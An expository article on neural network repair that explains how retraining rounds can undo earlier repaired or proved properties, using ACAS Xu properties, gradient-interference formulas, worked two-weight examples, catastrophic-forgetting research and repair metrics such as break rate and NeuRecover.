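# Regression of previously repaired properties during iterative neural network retraining

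## The retraining loop and the ways a repaired property can fail again

Neural network repair changes a trained network's weights so that the network meets a formal requirement it used to break. Repair usually proceeds in rounds. A program searches for an input on which the network gives a forbidden output, retraining corrects the network on that input, and the search begins again. The changed weights also affect the network's outputs on other inputs, so a new correction can undo an earlier one. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid retraining because it changes a controller's behaviour globally and may introduce new failures. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, think that retraining a verified network probably breaks its proved correctness, particularly when catastrophic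 forgetting occurs (the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on new data alone).

In software engineering, a regression is the return of an old fault. Here it means that a violation repaired in an earlier round has returned, or that a property proved in an earlier round is no longer proved. The term is unrelated to statistical regression.

### Properties, margins and the programs that check them

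Here, a neural network is a function N that turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. The hidden layers then typically replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Training changes the weights and constants, which together are written θ.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a property as a pair of sets: a region X of inputs, and the set Y of outputs that the network may give on that region. The network satisfies the property when

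N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

A property is hard to verify because the network's output must fall in Y for every input in X. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input number, and it contains infinitely many points, so testing individual points cannot prove that the property holds. A specification is a list of properties that the network must satisfy together. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

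The margin measures how badly an output fails. It is negative when the output violates the property at a given input, and zero or above when the property holds there. A property holds over its whole region exactly when the smallest margin in the region is not negative, so deciding whether it holds becomes a minimisation problem.

Two kinds of program look for counterexamples. One is a verifier, which proves the property for every input in the region, returns a counterexample, or gives up. In theory a verifier never has to give up, and Boetius and colleagues define it that way. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the task is NP-complete, and the known methods can take exponentially long on bad cases. Verifiers still routinely time out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes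 a benchmark built from 60,000 questions about whether small changes to an image can change its label. The tool that won the competition had 1,000 seconds for each question and left 2,994 unresolved. On one of the six networks, it left 14 per cent unresolved.

A falsifier is a quicker alternative. It searches for counterexamples, often by starting from random points and moving in directions that reduce the margin, but it cannot prove that none exist.

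### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of the work on repair uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues made an early prototype of it a benchmark for verification. The prototype replaces a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks of 300 ReLU nodes each. Each network receives five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is in use.

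Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Two of them will recur:

- Property 2: if the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, clear of conflict never has the highest score. It is never the worst advice.
- Property 3: if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, clear of conflict never has the lowest score. The network never advises it.

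If y₁ is the clear-of-conflict score and y₂ to y₅ are the other scores, the margin of property 2 is max(y₂, …, y₅) − y₁, and a margin for property 3 is y₁ − min(y₂, …, y₅). Repairing property 2 therefore tends to lower y₁, while repairing property 3 tends to raise it. The two requirements do not contradict each other, because property 2 applies only at distances beyond about 55,900 feet and property 3 only at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. If the repairs interfere with each other, it is because the network uses the same weights in both ranges.

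In the original experiments, Katz and colleagues found that property 3 held on all 42 networks they checked, while property 2 failed on 35 of 36. They traced the failures to a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory and accepted the behaviour, so the many later repairs of property 2 are more benchmark exercises than fixes for a dangerous system. Property 8, which limits the advice after an earlier "weak left", also failed on the one network tested, and they planned to retrain it. The verifier timed out on property 7. The benchmark is still in use, and the 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each.

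### One repair round, step by step

The goal of repair is to find the best-performing network that satisfies the property. Let J(θ) measure performance, with lower values being better; the ordinary training loss will do. The task is to minimise J(θ) while keeping the margin at zero or above at every point of X. This imposes infinitely many conditions, one for each point, which no training procedure can handle directly. Boetius and colleagues describe the repair loop as a way around this problem that replaces the infinite set with a finite, growing list of conditions. Each round has two steps.

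1. Remove the known counterexamples. Find weights that minimise J(θ) subject to a margin of at least zero at every counterexample found so far. In the first round the list is empty and this is plain training.
2. Search for the worst remaining violation. Hold the weights fixed and find the input in X with the smallest margin. If that margin is zero or more, the property is proved and the loop stops. Otherwise the input joins the list and a new round begins.

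For a specification with several properties, step 1 carries conditions from all of them and step 2 verifies each one separately.

Practical loops depart from this scheme in both steps. Retraining by gradient descent does not enforce conditions exactly; SpecRepair, a repair tool often used for comparison, adds a penalty to the training loss and retrains until the listed counterexamples are gone. In the search step, most available verifiers stop at the first counterexample because finding the worst one takes more computation. Boetius and colleagues tried both approaches on the 34 ACAS Xu networks they repaired for property 2, with three hours for each. Repair succeeded in all 34 cases with the verifier that stopped early and in 28 with the one that looked for the worst violation; the other six timed out. Many loops also run a falsifier first and call the verifier only when the falsifier finds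 no counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues found that the verifier often finds more at that point, so several more rounds follow instead of the single verifier run that would ideally supply the proof.

### Clearing counterexamples is weaker than proving the property

When step 1 succeeds, the network behaves correctly on a finite list of inputs, but it may still fail elsewhere in the region. Boetius and colleagues give a one-weight example that illustrates this, although they built it to show that a repair loop can run forever.

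Suppose a network computes N(x) = θ − x for x from 0 to 1, and the property requires the output to be at least zero, which holds only if θ is at least 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and minimizes J(θ) = |θ| while fixing every stored counterexample, so each round raises θ only as far as the newest counterexample requires. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the first round raises θ to 1, and the next search proves the property. If the verifier can return any counterexample, it might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Every stored counterexample then stays fixed, but the property never holds because θ only approaches 1/2.

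In the log of this loop, the property fails, passes on all known cases, and fails again, round after round. The violation at x = 0.9 existed in the first round and no round removed it, so this is not regression. An engineer who has kept the old weights can distinguish this pattern from regression by evaluating the new counterexample on the network from before the last retraining. If the margin was already negative on that earlier network, the last retraining did not cause the violation.

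The gap is wide in real networks too. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, also tested DL2, a method that builds logical constraints into training but does not prove that the trained network satisfies them. When they ran a verifier on the 36 ACAS Xu cases that DL2 had trained, 33 failed. Results from falsifiers can be just as misleading. Boetius and colleagues used one called BIM, which follows gradients from ten random starting points. It sped up repair considerably on an image classifier but found no counterexamples in the ACAS Xu networks, all of which were known to violate property 2. A team relying on BIM alone could have concluded that these networks satisfied the property, then blamed the next round of training for any violations a verifier found later.

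### Three kinds of regression

**(a) A returned counterexample** is a stored input that an earlier round repaired but that fails again. This cannot happen in the exact two-step loop, because step 1 keeps a condition for every stored counterexample. It happens when retraining uses only the newest counterexamples, or when a penalty discourages violations on the old ones without ruling them out. Running the network on the stored counterexamples and checking the signs of their margins detects the failure with little computation. Ladner and colleagues point out that when a margin is very close to zero, its sign can change with the numerical details of how a computer evaluates the network, which is why the competition fixes the software version. Step 1 can also require a margin slightly above zero, and Boetius and colleagues required 0.0001 in most of their experiments.

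**(b) A new violation in a clean region.** The property fails at a previously unrecorded input in a region where it used to hold. A region counts as clean only if the property was proved there. If a falsifier had only searched the region and found nothing, the violation may be a leftover of the kind just described.

The exact loop does not protect against this kind of failure, and the properties that held from the start are the most exposed. A network that satisfies property 3 has never produced a counterexample to it, so when repair of property 2 begins, the list in step 1 contains no condition about property 3. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) treats this as a separate problem. Its method divides a controller's possible starting states into regions and repairs the failing regions one at a time. Regions that passed verification before the repair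 still pass afterwards.

**(c) A lost proof.** The verifier proved the property before the retraining round but stops without an answer afterwards, and no violation is known. The network may still satisfy the property; as Kresse and colleagues note for controllers, failure to certify one does not mean that it is unsafe. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark generator called Relusplitter, which turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by disturbing stable neurons, which are always on or always off throughout the region. If a rewrite that leaves every output unchanged can put a proof out of reach, retraining presumably can too. A longer time limit sometimes recovers the proof. Until it does, the property is no longer guaranteed and its status is "open".

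The usual checks differ in which of these they can show:

| Check after a round | (a) Returned counterexample | (b) New violation | (c) Lost proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun stored counterexamples | Yes, every one on file | No | No |
| Falsifier | Sometimes | Sometimes; finding nothing proves nothing | No |
| Verifier | Shows that the property fails, perhaps at a different input | Yes, if it finishes | Yes, as a timeout or "unknown" where there was a proof |
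| Accuracy on test data | Only by luck | Only by luck | No |

Accuracy is separate from all three. A violation can occupy a small region of the input space that contains no test examples, so a property can break while accuracy stays level. Accuracy can also fall while the property holds. To measure the side effects of repair, Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired ACAS Xu network with its original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, leaving out the counterexamples. The two networks typically gave the same advisory on about 99.5 per cent of the grid. One network, repaired with a falsifier's help and verified to satisfy property 2, agreed with its original on only 14.5 per cent. Its scores had changed by only 0.16 on average, about as much as in another repair of the same network that kept 99.5 per cent agreement, but evidently enough of them had changed order to alter most of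 the advisories.

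## Why a new round of training undoes an earlier repair

A repair round trains the network on a loss that measures the newest violations, and this changes weights that every earlier repair also depends on. Whether an earlier repair still holds depends on which direction the weights move and how much margin the repair had.

### The effect of one training step on an old margin

Let m(θ) be the margin at a counterexample that an earlier round repaired, and let L(θ) be the loss that the new round minimises. The gradient of a function, written ∇, lists how fast the function rises as each weight rises. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way against the gradient of L:

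θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. For a short move, the change in m is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the move, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Therefore

m(θ′) − m(θ) ≈ −η ∇m(θ)·∇L(θ).

The old margin falls when the inner product is positive, and the old repair fails once the margin drops below zero. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the same formula for an old loss instead of an old margin, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size. It calls steps that raise the old loss "interference" and steps that lower it "synergy".

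Often the new loss L is the size of another violation. If n(θ) is the negative margin under repair, then L = −n, and a gradient step of size η changes the old margin m by about η ∇m·∇n. The two repairs help each other when this inner product is positive and damage each other when it is negative. In ACAS Xu, a single parameter can contribute to such a conflict between properties 2 and 3. Raising the output-layer bias for the clear-of-conflict score y₁ by one unit lowers the margin of property 2 by one and raises the margin of property 3 by one. Because the bias is the same for every input, it contributes −1 to the inner product however far apart the two inputs are. The other weights may offset this or make it worse.

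Most repair procedures stop as soon as the violation is gone, which leaves a thin margin and makes the repair fragile. Pushing further usually lowers performance, so the best weights that satisfy the repair conditions tend to lie exactly at the limit. Boetius and colleagues required a margin of 0.0001 in most of their experiments. If the inner product is 1 and the step size is 0.001, a single step removes ten times that margin. A margin of 0.1 would last for about a hundred such steps.

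Most training programs add momentum, a running average of earlier gradients, and rescale the step separately for each weight, so the step they take differs from the plain gradient step. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore measures interference using the weight change that the optimiser actually applies, as ∇m·(θ′ − θ), which does not involve the new loss. Using the actual change matters in a repair loop because momentum left over from one property can keep lowering a margin after training has moved on to the next.

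Over a whole round, the errors of the approximation add up too. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, bound the expected rise in an old training loss after K further steps of constant size η:

rise ≤ −A + ½βη²g²K.

Here A is the sum, over all steps, of η times the inner product of the old and new loss gradients, g caps the length of the gradients, and β caps how quickly they change. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, but the second term still halves. The bound assumes smooth losses. ReLU networks meet this assumption only approximately, because their gradients jump when a neuron switches on or off.

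Zheng and colleagues also compared A with measured forgetting in an image classifier that learned ten groups of ten classes in turn. When the step size kept shrinking throughout training, −A and the measured forgetting were close and fluctuated together. When the step size jumped back up at the start of each group, the two differed visibly. With a constant step size, A was large and positive, which on its own would predict that the old groups improved. The inner product is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a long round of large steps, although it is a good guide to the effect of one short step.

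### Two conditions repaired in turn

The smallest useful example has two weights and no hidden layer. The network computes a score w·x, and there are two conditions:

- at a = (1, 1) the score must be at least 1;
- at b = (1, 0.5) the score must be at most 0.

The weights start at (0, 0). Each correction makes the smallest change to the weights, in Euclidean distance, that fixes the violated condition. If the score at an input x is off by δ, the correction adds or subtracts δ/‖x‖² times x, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x.

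| Correction | Weights | Score at a (at least 1) | Score at b (at most 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fix a | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fix b | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fix a | (0.35, 0.65) | 1 | 0.675 |
| Fix b | (−0.19, 0.38) | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fix a | (0.215, 0.785) | 1 | 0.6075 |

Each correction succeeds, but each one after the first breaks the condition that the previous one fixed. The margin at a is w·a − 1, with gradient a, and the margin at b is −w·b, with gradient −b. The inner product of these gradients is −1.5, so by the interaction formula, a gradient step that raises one margin lowers the other.

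The violation at b nevertheless shrinks, from 0.75 to 0.675 to 0.6075, by a factor of 0.9 per cycle. Removing a violation of size δ at b lowers the score at a by δ(a·b)/‖b‖². Restoring the score at a then raises the score at b by that amount times (a·b)/‖a‖². The new violation at b is therefore

δ (a·b)² / (‖a‖²‖b‖²) = δ × 2.25/2.5 = 0.9δ.

The fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between a and b, which is about 18 degrees. At this rate, bringing the violation below 0.01 takes about 41 cycles.

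The weights approach (−1, 2), where both conditions hold exactly. A solver given both conditions together would find that point directly. Every correction brings the weights closer to it, even when the correction breaks a condition that held before. The distance starts at 2.24 and falls to 2.12, then 2.01. This progress is visible in a log of violation sizes but not in a log of passes and failures.

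The loop never finishes, because the violation keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If each correction instead overshoots slightly, aiming for 1.01 at a and −0.01 at b, both original conditions hold after 42 cycles.

### Oscillation that dies out and oscillation that cannot

If b is instead (0.5, 0.5) and the rest is unchanged, no weights satisfy both conditions. Since b is half of a, a score of at least 1 at a forces a score of at least 0.5 at b, where the limit is 0. The first correction moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), where the score at b exceeds its limit by 0.5. The second moves them back to (0, 0), and the cycle repeats forever.

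In the first few rounds, two properties can fail in turn whether or not any weights satisfy both conditions. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, prove that this oscillation dies out for a family of linear classifiers if some weights solve all the tasks and the tasks recur in a fixed cycle. Their learner makes the smallest weight change that completely solves the current task, then moves to the next, and the remaining violations shrink geometrically. The tasks have to recur, because the paper also constructs a sequence of compatible tasks, each seen once, that leaves the learner far from a joint solution however many tasks it sees. A repair loop that never returns to its old conditions has no protection against this outcome.

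Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, train a linear classifier on each task for a fixed number of gradient steps, without solving it completely, before switching to the next. If the tasks are compatible and repeat in a cycle, the forgetting per cycle still vanishes with a small enough step size. If the tasks are incompatible, the weights converge to the minimum of the summed loss, a compromise that misclassifies some examples.

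The angle between two tasks sets the speed, and in a slightly counterintuitive way. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied tasks that require exact output values and share a common solution. With a single angle θ between two tasks, the average loss after k fits is at most

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) (1 − cos²θ),

with the data and the solution scaled to length 1 or less. At 0 and 90 degrees there is no forgetting. After one cycle (k = 2) the worst angle is 45 degrees, with a bound of 0.125, against 0.045 at the 18 degrees of the worked example. After ten cycles the order has reversed: the bound at 45 degrees is below 0.000001, while at 18 degrees it is still about 0.007. Nearly aligned tasks do little damage at first but take a long time to settle.

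Endless alternation between contradictory conditions is a classical result. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) reviews a theorem that Cheney and Goldstein proved in 1959. It concerns two convex sets (sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points) with flat faces and no point in common. Moving back and forth between the sets, each time to the nearest point, leads to a pair of points, one in each set, that are as close together as the sets allow. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) are such a pair. With three or more sets, the process can still settle into a cycle, but the points in the cycle need not be as close together as possible. *The best approximation tuple* (Censor and Reem, 2026) recalls a proof that no single function has these cycles as its minimisers for every choice of sets.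 Three contradictory properties repaired in turn may therefore settle into a cycle that is not a sensible compromise between them.

Small corrections can make a contradiction hard to see. Suppose each correction in the contradictory example covers only a tenth of the required distance. The score at a ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47, when it should be at least 1, and the score at b between about 0.26 and 0.24, when it should be at most 0. Both conditions keep failing, yet the weights have almost stopped moving and the training curve looks as if it has converged. In 1983, Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved in general for linear equations that the cycle approaches a least-squares compromise as each correction covers a smaller fraction of the distance.

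If a repair log shows a violation shrinking steadily at the same point in successive cycles, this suggests that the conditions are compatible. A flat line is harder to interpret. At an angle of 5.7 degrees, the violation falls by only 1 per cent per cycle, and the worked example would need 430 cycles instead of 41. Over ten rounds, such a slow decrease is difficult to distinguish from a real contradiction.

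### Catastrophic forgetting

Psychologists and connectionist modellers met the same problem in the late 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits two papers with drawing attention to it. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the addition sums involving one and then the sums involving two, and the network lost the first set. In 1990 Ratcliff found that new learning could wipe out well-learned material in several other types of network. The loss surprised the field because it was abrupt, whereas human forgetting in comparable experiments is gradual. The usual explanation is that one set of weights stores everything. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one example to others, but it also lets new examples overwrite old ones.

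A repair loop that trains only on the newest counterexamples repeats the original forgetting experiment, with satisfying the property at the stored inputs as the old task. However, studies of forgetting usually report the average rise in loss or fall in accuracy over old data, and these averages can stay level even when the network stops satisfying a property.

Experiments in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) support the role of opposed gradients in forgetting. The second task ranged from identical to the first to its exact reverse, with opposite targets on the same inputs. When the tasks were identical, forgetting was absent or slightly negative, because further training still improved the first task. Forgetting was greatest for the reversed task, where the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, and much smaller for a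 task halfway between. The reversed task corresponds to the contradictory pair of conditions above, so no training method could have prevented all of that forgetting. The paper presents gradient overlap as a local diagnostic rather than a full theory of forgetting.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained large language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had previously answered correctly. Among the old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new ones, it compared the third with the strongest opposition to the third with the weakest. Most of the forgetting was in the third with the strongest opposition. This suggests that stored counterexamples can be ranked by their risk of being forgotten before a round of retraining begins.

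### What changes in a deep network

The gradients a and −b in the two-weight example never change, but in a deep network the gradients depend on the current weights, so two repairs that help each other in one round may conflict in the next. For example, a network might have one hidden neuron, h = max(0, ux), and two outputs, y₁ = v₁h and y₂ = v₂h. One property requires y₁ to be high at a positive input x, and another requires y₂ to be high at a positive input x′. While the neuron is on at both inputs, the inner product of the two margin gradients is v₁v₂xx′. If v₁ and v₂ are both positive, raising u helps both properties. If a later round turns v₂ negative, raising u for the first property damages the second. If the neuron is off at x′, the inner product is zero, but only until another update switches the neuron on.

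Changes in the internal features seem to make forgetting worse in general. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) used a single setting to move networks gradually from "lazy" training, in which the hidden features hardly change, to "rich" training, in which they change a lot, and found more forgetting as feature learning increased. The linear theory applies best to lazy training, and Evron and colleagues note in their regression paper that their results carry over to networks in that regime. But that theory was built for very wide networks, and the ACAS Xu networks are small. In these small networks, the weights that satisfy a condition need not form a convex set, and the guarantee that a compatible pair of repairs will converge no longer holds.

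Repairing the output at one point also changes it at other points. The interaction formula applies to the margin at any input in any region, stored or not. In the linear example, the first correction at b subtracts 0.6b from the weights, which lowers the score at every input x by 0.6 b·x. Only inputs at right angles to b keep their scores. A deep network has no such simple rule for which scores will change or by how much, and the input with the smallest margin after the update may be one that was never close to failing.

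Termination is much harder to prove for deep networks than for simple models. Boetius and colleagues show that the exact loop, in which the verifier always returns the worst violation, terminates for linear regression models with linear properties and for single ReLU neurons. In these models, the worst violation can always be found at a corner of the input box. Because the box has finitely many corners, the loop eventually has no new conditions to add. In a deep network, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the box and can move when the weights change. For bounded input regions, which include all the usual benchmarks, they could neither prove that the exact loop terminates nor construct a case in which it runs forever. They did construct such a case for an unbounded region, where the counterexamples diverge to infinity. The 34 successful repairs of property 2 are encouraging evidence,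 but they cover only one property on one family of small networks.

### Why a small change in the weights is not a safeguard

Some repair methods try to limit side effects by keeping the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. This helps on average, but closeness alone does not guarantee that earlier properties still hold. In the worked example, the solution (−1, 2) satisfies both conditions with zero margin. Changing the first weight by 0.01, to −0.99, raises the score at b to 0.01 and breaks the second condition. Moving to (−201, 302) satisfies both conditions, with scores of 101 at a and −50 at b. Only about one direction in twenty from (−1, 2) preserves both conditions, and this proportion is the same however short the move.

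*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a general form of this for networks whose hidden features stay fixed. If φ(x) is the list of features at input x and Δ is the change in the output weights, forgetting on an old task equals

½ Δᵀ Σ Δ,

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the old task's data. Put more simply, it is half the average squared change in the output. A large Δ costs nothing if it lies in directions that the old inputs never activate, while a small Δ along a heavily used direction can be expensive. Even a cost of zero would not protect a property, because the formula only averages over the old data.

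Later layers can amplify a small weight change in an early layer. If they multiply an early neuron's output by 100, changing one of that neuron's weights by 0.01 can move the final score by 1 for each unit of input. Any limit on how far the weights can safely move therefore depends on the network and its current weights.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the idea of a small change with a certified region, a connected set of weight settings that includes the current one and in which every setting provably meets the requirement. The paper's requirement is average performance on an earlier task, which is weaker than a property that must hold at every input, but the same definition would work for either. An ordinary verifier's proof covers only the exact weights it examined, so the region it certifies is a single point and allows no update.

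## Checking every round for properties that were lost

Once a repair round changes the weights, every earlier proof is out of date. The safe rule is to treat every property as open until a check on the new weights settles it, even if the round did not target that property or it has never failed.

### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Run the network on every stored counterexample, for every property, and record the margins. A few thousand inputs take well under a second on a network the size of ACAS Xu.
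2. Run a falsifier on every property, starting some searches from stored counterexamples and others from random points. Any new counterexample joins the store. If the search finds nothing, the property stays open.
3. Run the verifier on every property that still has no counterexample on the current weights.

The verifier takes up nearly all the time spent on these checks. The ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition could take six hours if they ran one after another and each reached the time limit. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real retraining loop. The loop trained a network to certify that a spacecraft's docking controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states, and retrained the network whenever the verifier found a counterexample. It produced 680 verification queries. The verifier settled 189 without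 dividing the input region, but the other 491 took 84.1 seconds each on average, or about eleven and a half hours in all.

Testing the stored counterexamples and running the falsifier take little enough computation to do every round. Full verification can wait until these checks find no violations, but it must then cover every property on the exact weights that will be deployed. Rounding the weights to a shorter number format afterwards counts as another update. Between full verifications, it makes sense to verify the property just repaired and any property previously proved by only a small margin.

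If the team delays checking, it may spend several rounds retraining a network that has already lost a property. If it saves the weights after every round, a binary search can find where the loss occurred. Four verifier runs are enough for 16 rounds. But if the property was lost and recovered more than once, the search finds only one of the losses.

### A table of properties against rounds

The results belong in a table with one row per property and one column per round. The results in the table below are invented. Round 0 is the network before any repair.

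| Property | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | proved | proved | fails | proved |
| B | proved | fails | proved | proved | fails |
| C | proved | proved | fails | proved | proved |
| D | proved | proved | proved | open | open |
| E | fails | fails | fails | proved | proved |
| **Total proved** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Lost** | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
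| **Proved for the first time** | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Regained** | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the four rounds, properties lost their proved status five times, regained it three times and gained it for the first time twice. The total number of proved properties never changes, so a log of totals would not show any of this. A, B and C oscillate, failing in turn. E is a gain that has lasted so far. D has no known counterexample, but the verifier has been unable to prove it since round 3, so it needs a longer time limit before anyone tries to repair it.

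Losses and gains need separate rows because they cancel out in the total. Regained properties also need their own row, since a loop that keeps losing and recovering the same property can otherwise appear to make steady progress.

The table is only reliable if the checks stay the same from round to round. A shorter time limit or a new version of the verifier can turn "proved" into "open" without any change in the network. If nobody ran the verifier on a property in some round, the cell should read "not checked", because copying "proved" from the previous column would hide any loss. Recording the smallest known margin in each cell also helps, because shrinking violations suggest that an oscillation is dying out.

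### What the published measures count

Most studies of repair count individual test inputs. An input is patched if the network was wrong on it before the repair and right afterwards, and broken if the reverse happened. The common measures differ mainly in what they divide by:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Patched inputs | Inputs that were wrong before |
| Break rate | Broken inputs | Inputs that were right before |
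| Negative flip rate | Broken inputs | All test inputs |
| Drawdown | Net fall in accuracy on a separate test set | All inputs in that set |
| Negative side effect | Regions that were correct before and are incorrect after | Regions that were correct before |

Studies of repair under hard constraints also count "introduced bugs", meaning samples that met the requirement before the repair and violate it afterwards.

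Repair and break rates are easy to misread side by side because they are percentages of different totals. If a network is right on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs, a repair rate of 5 per cent means that retraining fixed 50 of the 1,000 errors, and a break rate of 1 per cent means that it introduced 90 new errors among the 9,000 inputs the network had got right.

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many correct answers become wrong, if a similar number of wrong answers become correct. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on five image datasets. One method, Editable Training, barely changed accuracy on a variant of the CIFAR-10 object images, from 65.54 to 65.48 per cent. Yet its negative flip rate was 12.45 per cent, meaning that about 1,245 of the 10,000 test images went from right to wrong. Nearly as many went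 the other way. Across the study, methods that fixed more faults usually broke more correct answers too. Methods fixed more than 5 per cent of the faults without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases.

Drawdown has the same limitation because it is a net figure. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to measure the side effects of repairing an image classifier on images it had misclassified. Repairing the best layer kept drawdown below 6 per cent, while repairing earlier layers could lead to much higher drawdown. A fine-tuning baseline had very low drawdown but corrected few of the target images, so drawdown is hard to interpret without the repair rate.

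Some methods use the net change in accuracy when deciding whether to accept a repair. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, require the violation score to fall below a threshold and accuracy to drop by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 per cent on 10,000 inputs, a repair that caused new errors on 1,500 inputs and corrected 1,400 others would meet the accuracy condition, because the net loss is 100 inputs, or 1 per cent.

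The negative side effect is a closer fit for a repair loop because it counts regions. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) applies it to linear regions, within which every ReLU stays on or stays off. The network is therefore linear within each region, so a program can check the whole region exactly. Fu and Li warn that if this measure is above zero, a new repair may undo an earlier one and lead to "a circular repair problem".

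Fu and Li repaired a simplified version of ACAS Xu that violated one property in 87 regions. They then checked 79 regions where the network had satisfied the mirror-image property, in which the intruder approaches from the other side. The method from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* made 4 per cent of these correct regions incorrect when it repaired 10 faulty regions, and 8 per cent when it repaired 20 or 50. Repairing all 87 broke none of them, but accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9 per cent to 85.6. Fu and Li's method, which adds a small correcting network for each faulty region and leaves the original weights unchanged, broke no correct regions in any of these tests.

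For properties over larger regions, the matching measure is the number of regions where the property was proved before the round but not after it. Some of the replay experiments discussed later track such counts every round.

### NeuRecover: using training history to limit regressions

*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for repairing image classifiers while breaking as few correct answers as possible. It builds on an earlier tool, Arachne, which finds last-layer weights that strongly affect the output for misclassified images and searches for better values for those weights alone. Arachne chooses the weights without checking whether correctly classified images also depend on them.

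NeuRecover uses the training history to make that choice. It compares the final network with the network one epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Some images went from right to wrong in that last epoch, and others went from wrong to right. Tokui and colleagues call them regressed and improved data. NeuRecover then measures each weight's influence on both groups in two ways: by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, and by the signal that passes through the weight. The weights it selects are

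(B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp).

W_diff is the set of weights that changed most in the last epoch. B_reg and F_reg are the sets of weights with the most influence on regressed images, measured by gradient and by signal respectively, and B_imp and F_imp are the equivalent sets for improved images. NeuRecover changes the weights that both changed most and strongly influence the regressed images, except those that rank high on both measures for the improved images.

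A particle swarm then searches for new values. It moves 200 candidate settings at once, pulling each towards the best found so far. A candidate scores higher when it corrects a larger share of the misclassified images and leaves intact a larger share of the sampled images that were already classified correctly. A factor α sets how much the second share counts. The sample favours correctly classified images with large errors, since these are closest to being misclassified.

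Tokui and colleagues tested three network architectures on each of three datasets: GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They compared NeuRecover with Arachne and with retraining from scratch using extra data, including misclassified images. The table gives approximate numbers of patched and broken test images for four of the nine networks, calculated from the published rates and totals.

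| Dataset and network | NeuRecover: patched / broken | Arachne: patched / broken | Retraining: patched / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 8-layer | 60 / 200 | 50 / 90 | 220 / 130 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer | 150 / 370 | 330 / 1,040 | 970 / 830 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 320 / 330 | 210 / 310 | 690 / 410 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 120 / 130 | 420 / 1,720 | 320 / 190 |

Retraining raised accuracy on all nine networks. On the 8-layer CIFAR-10 network the gain was only about 1.5 percentage points, yet some 1,800 of the 10,000 test images switched between right and wrong. Tokui and colleagues call this a "shuffling effect" and found that many images improved while others regressed, even within a single class. Engineers who have to judge whether each failure is acceptable then have a new set of failures to examine. Some of the shuffling probably comes from training a new network from scratch, so these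 figures may overstate the shuffling in a repair loop that continues from its current weights.

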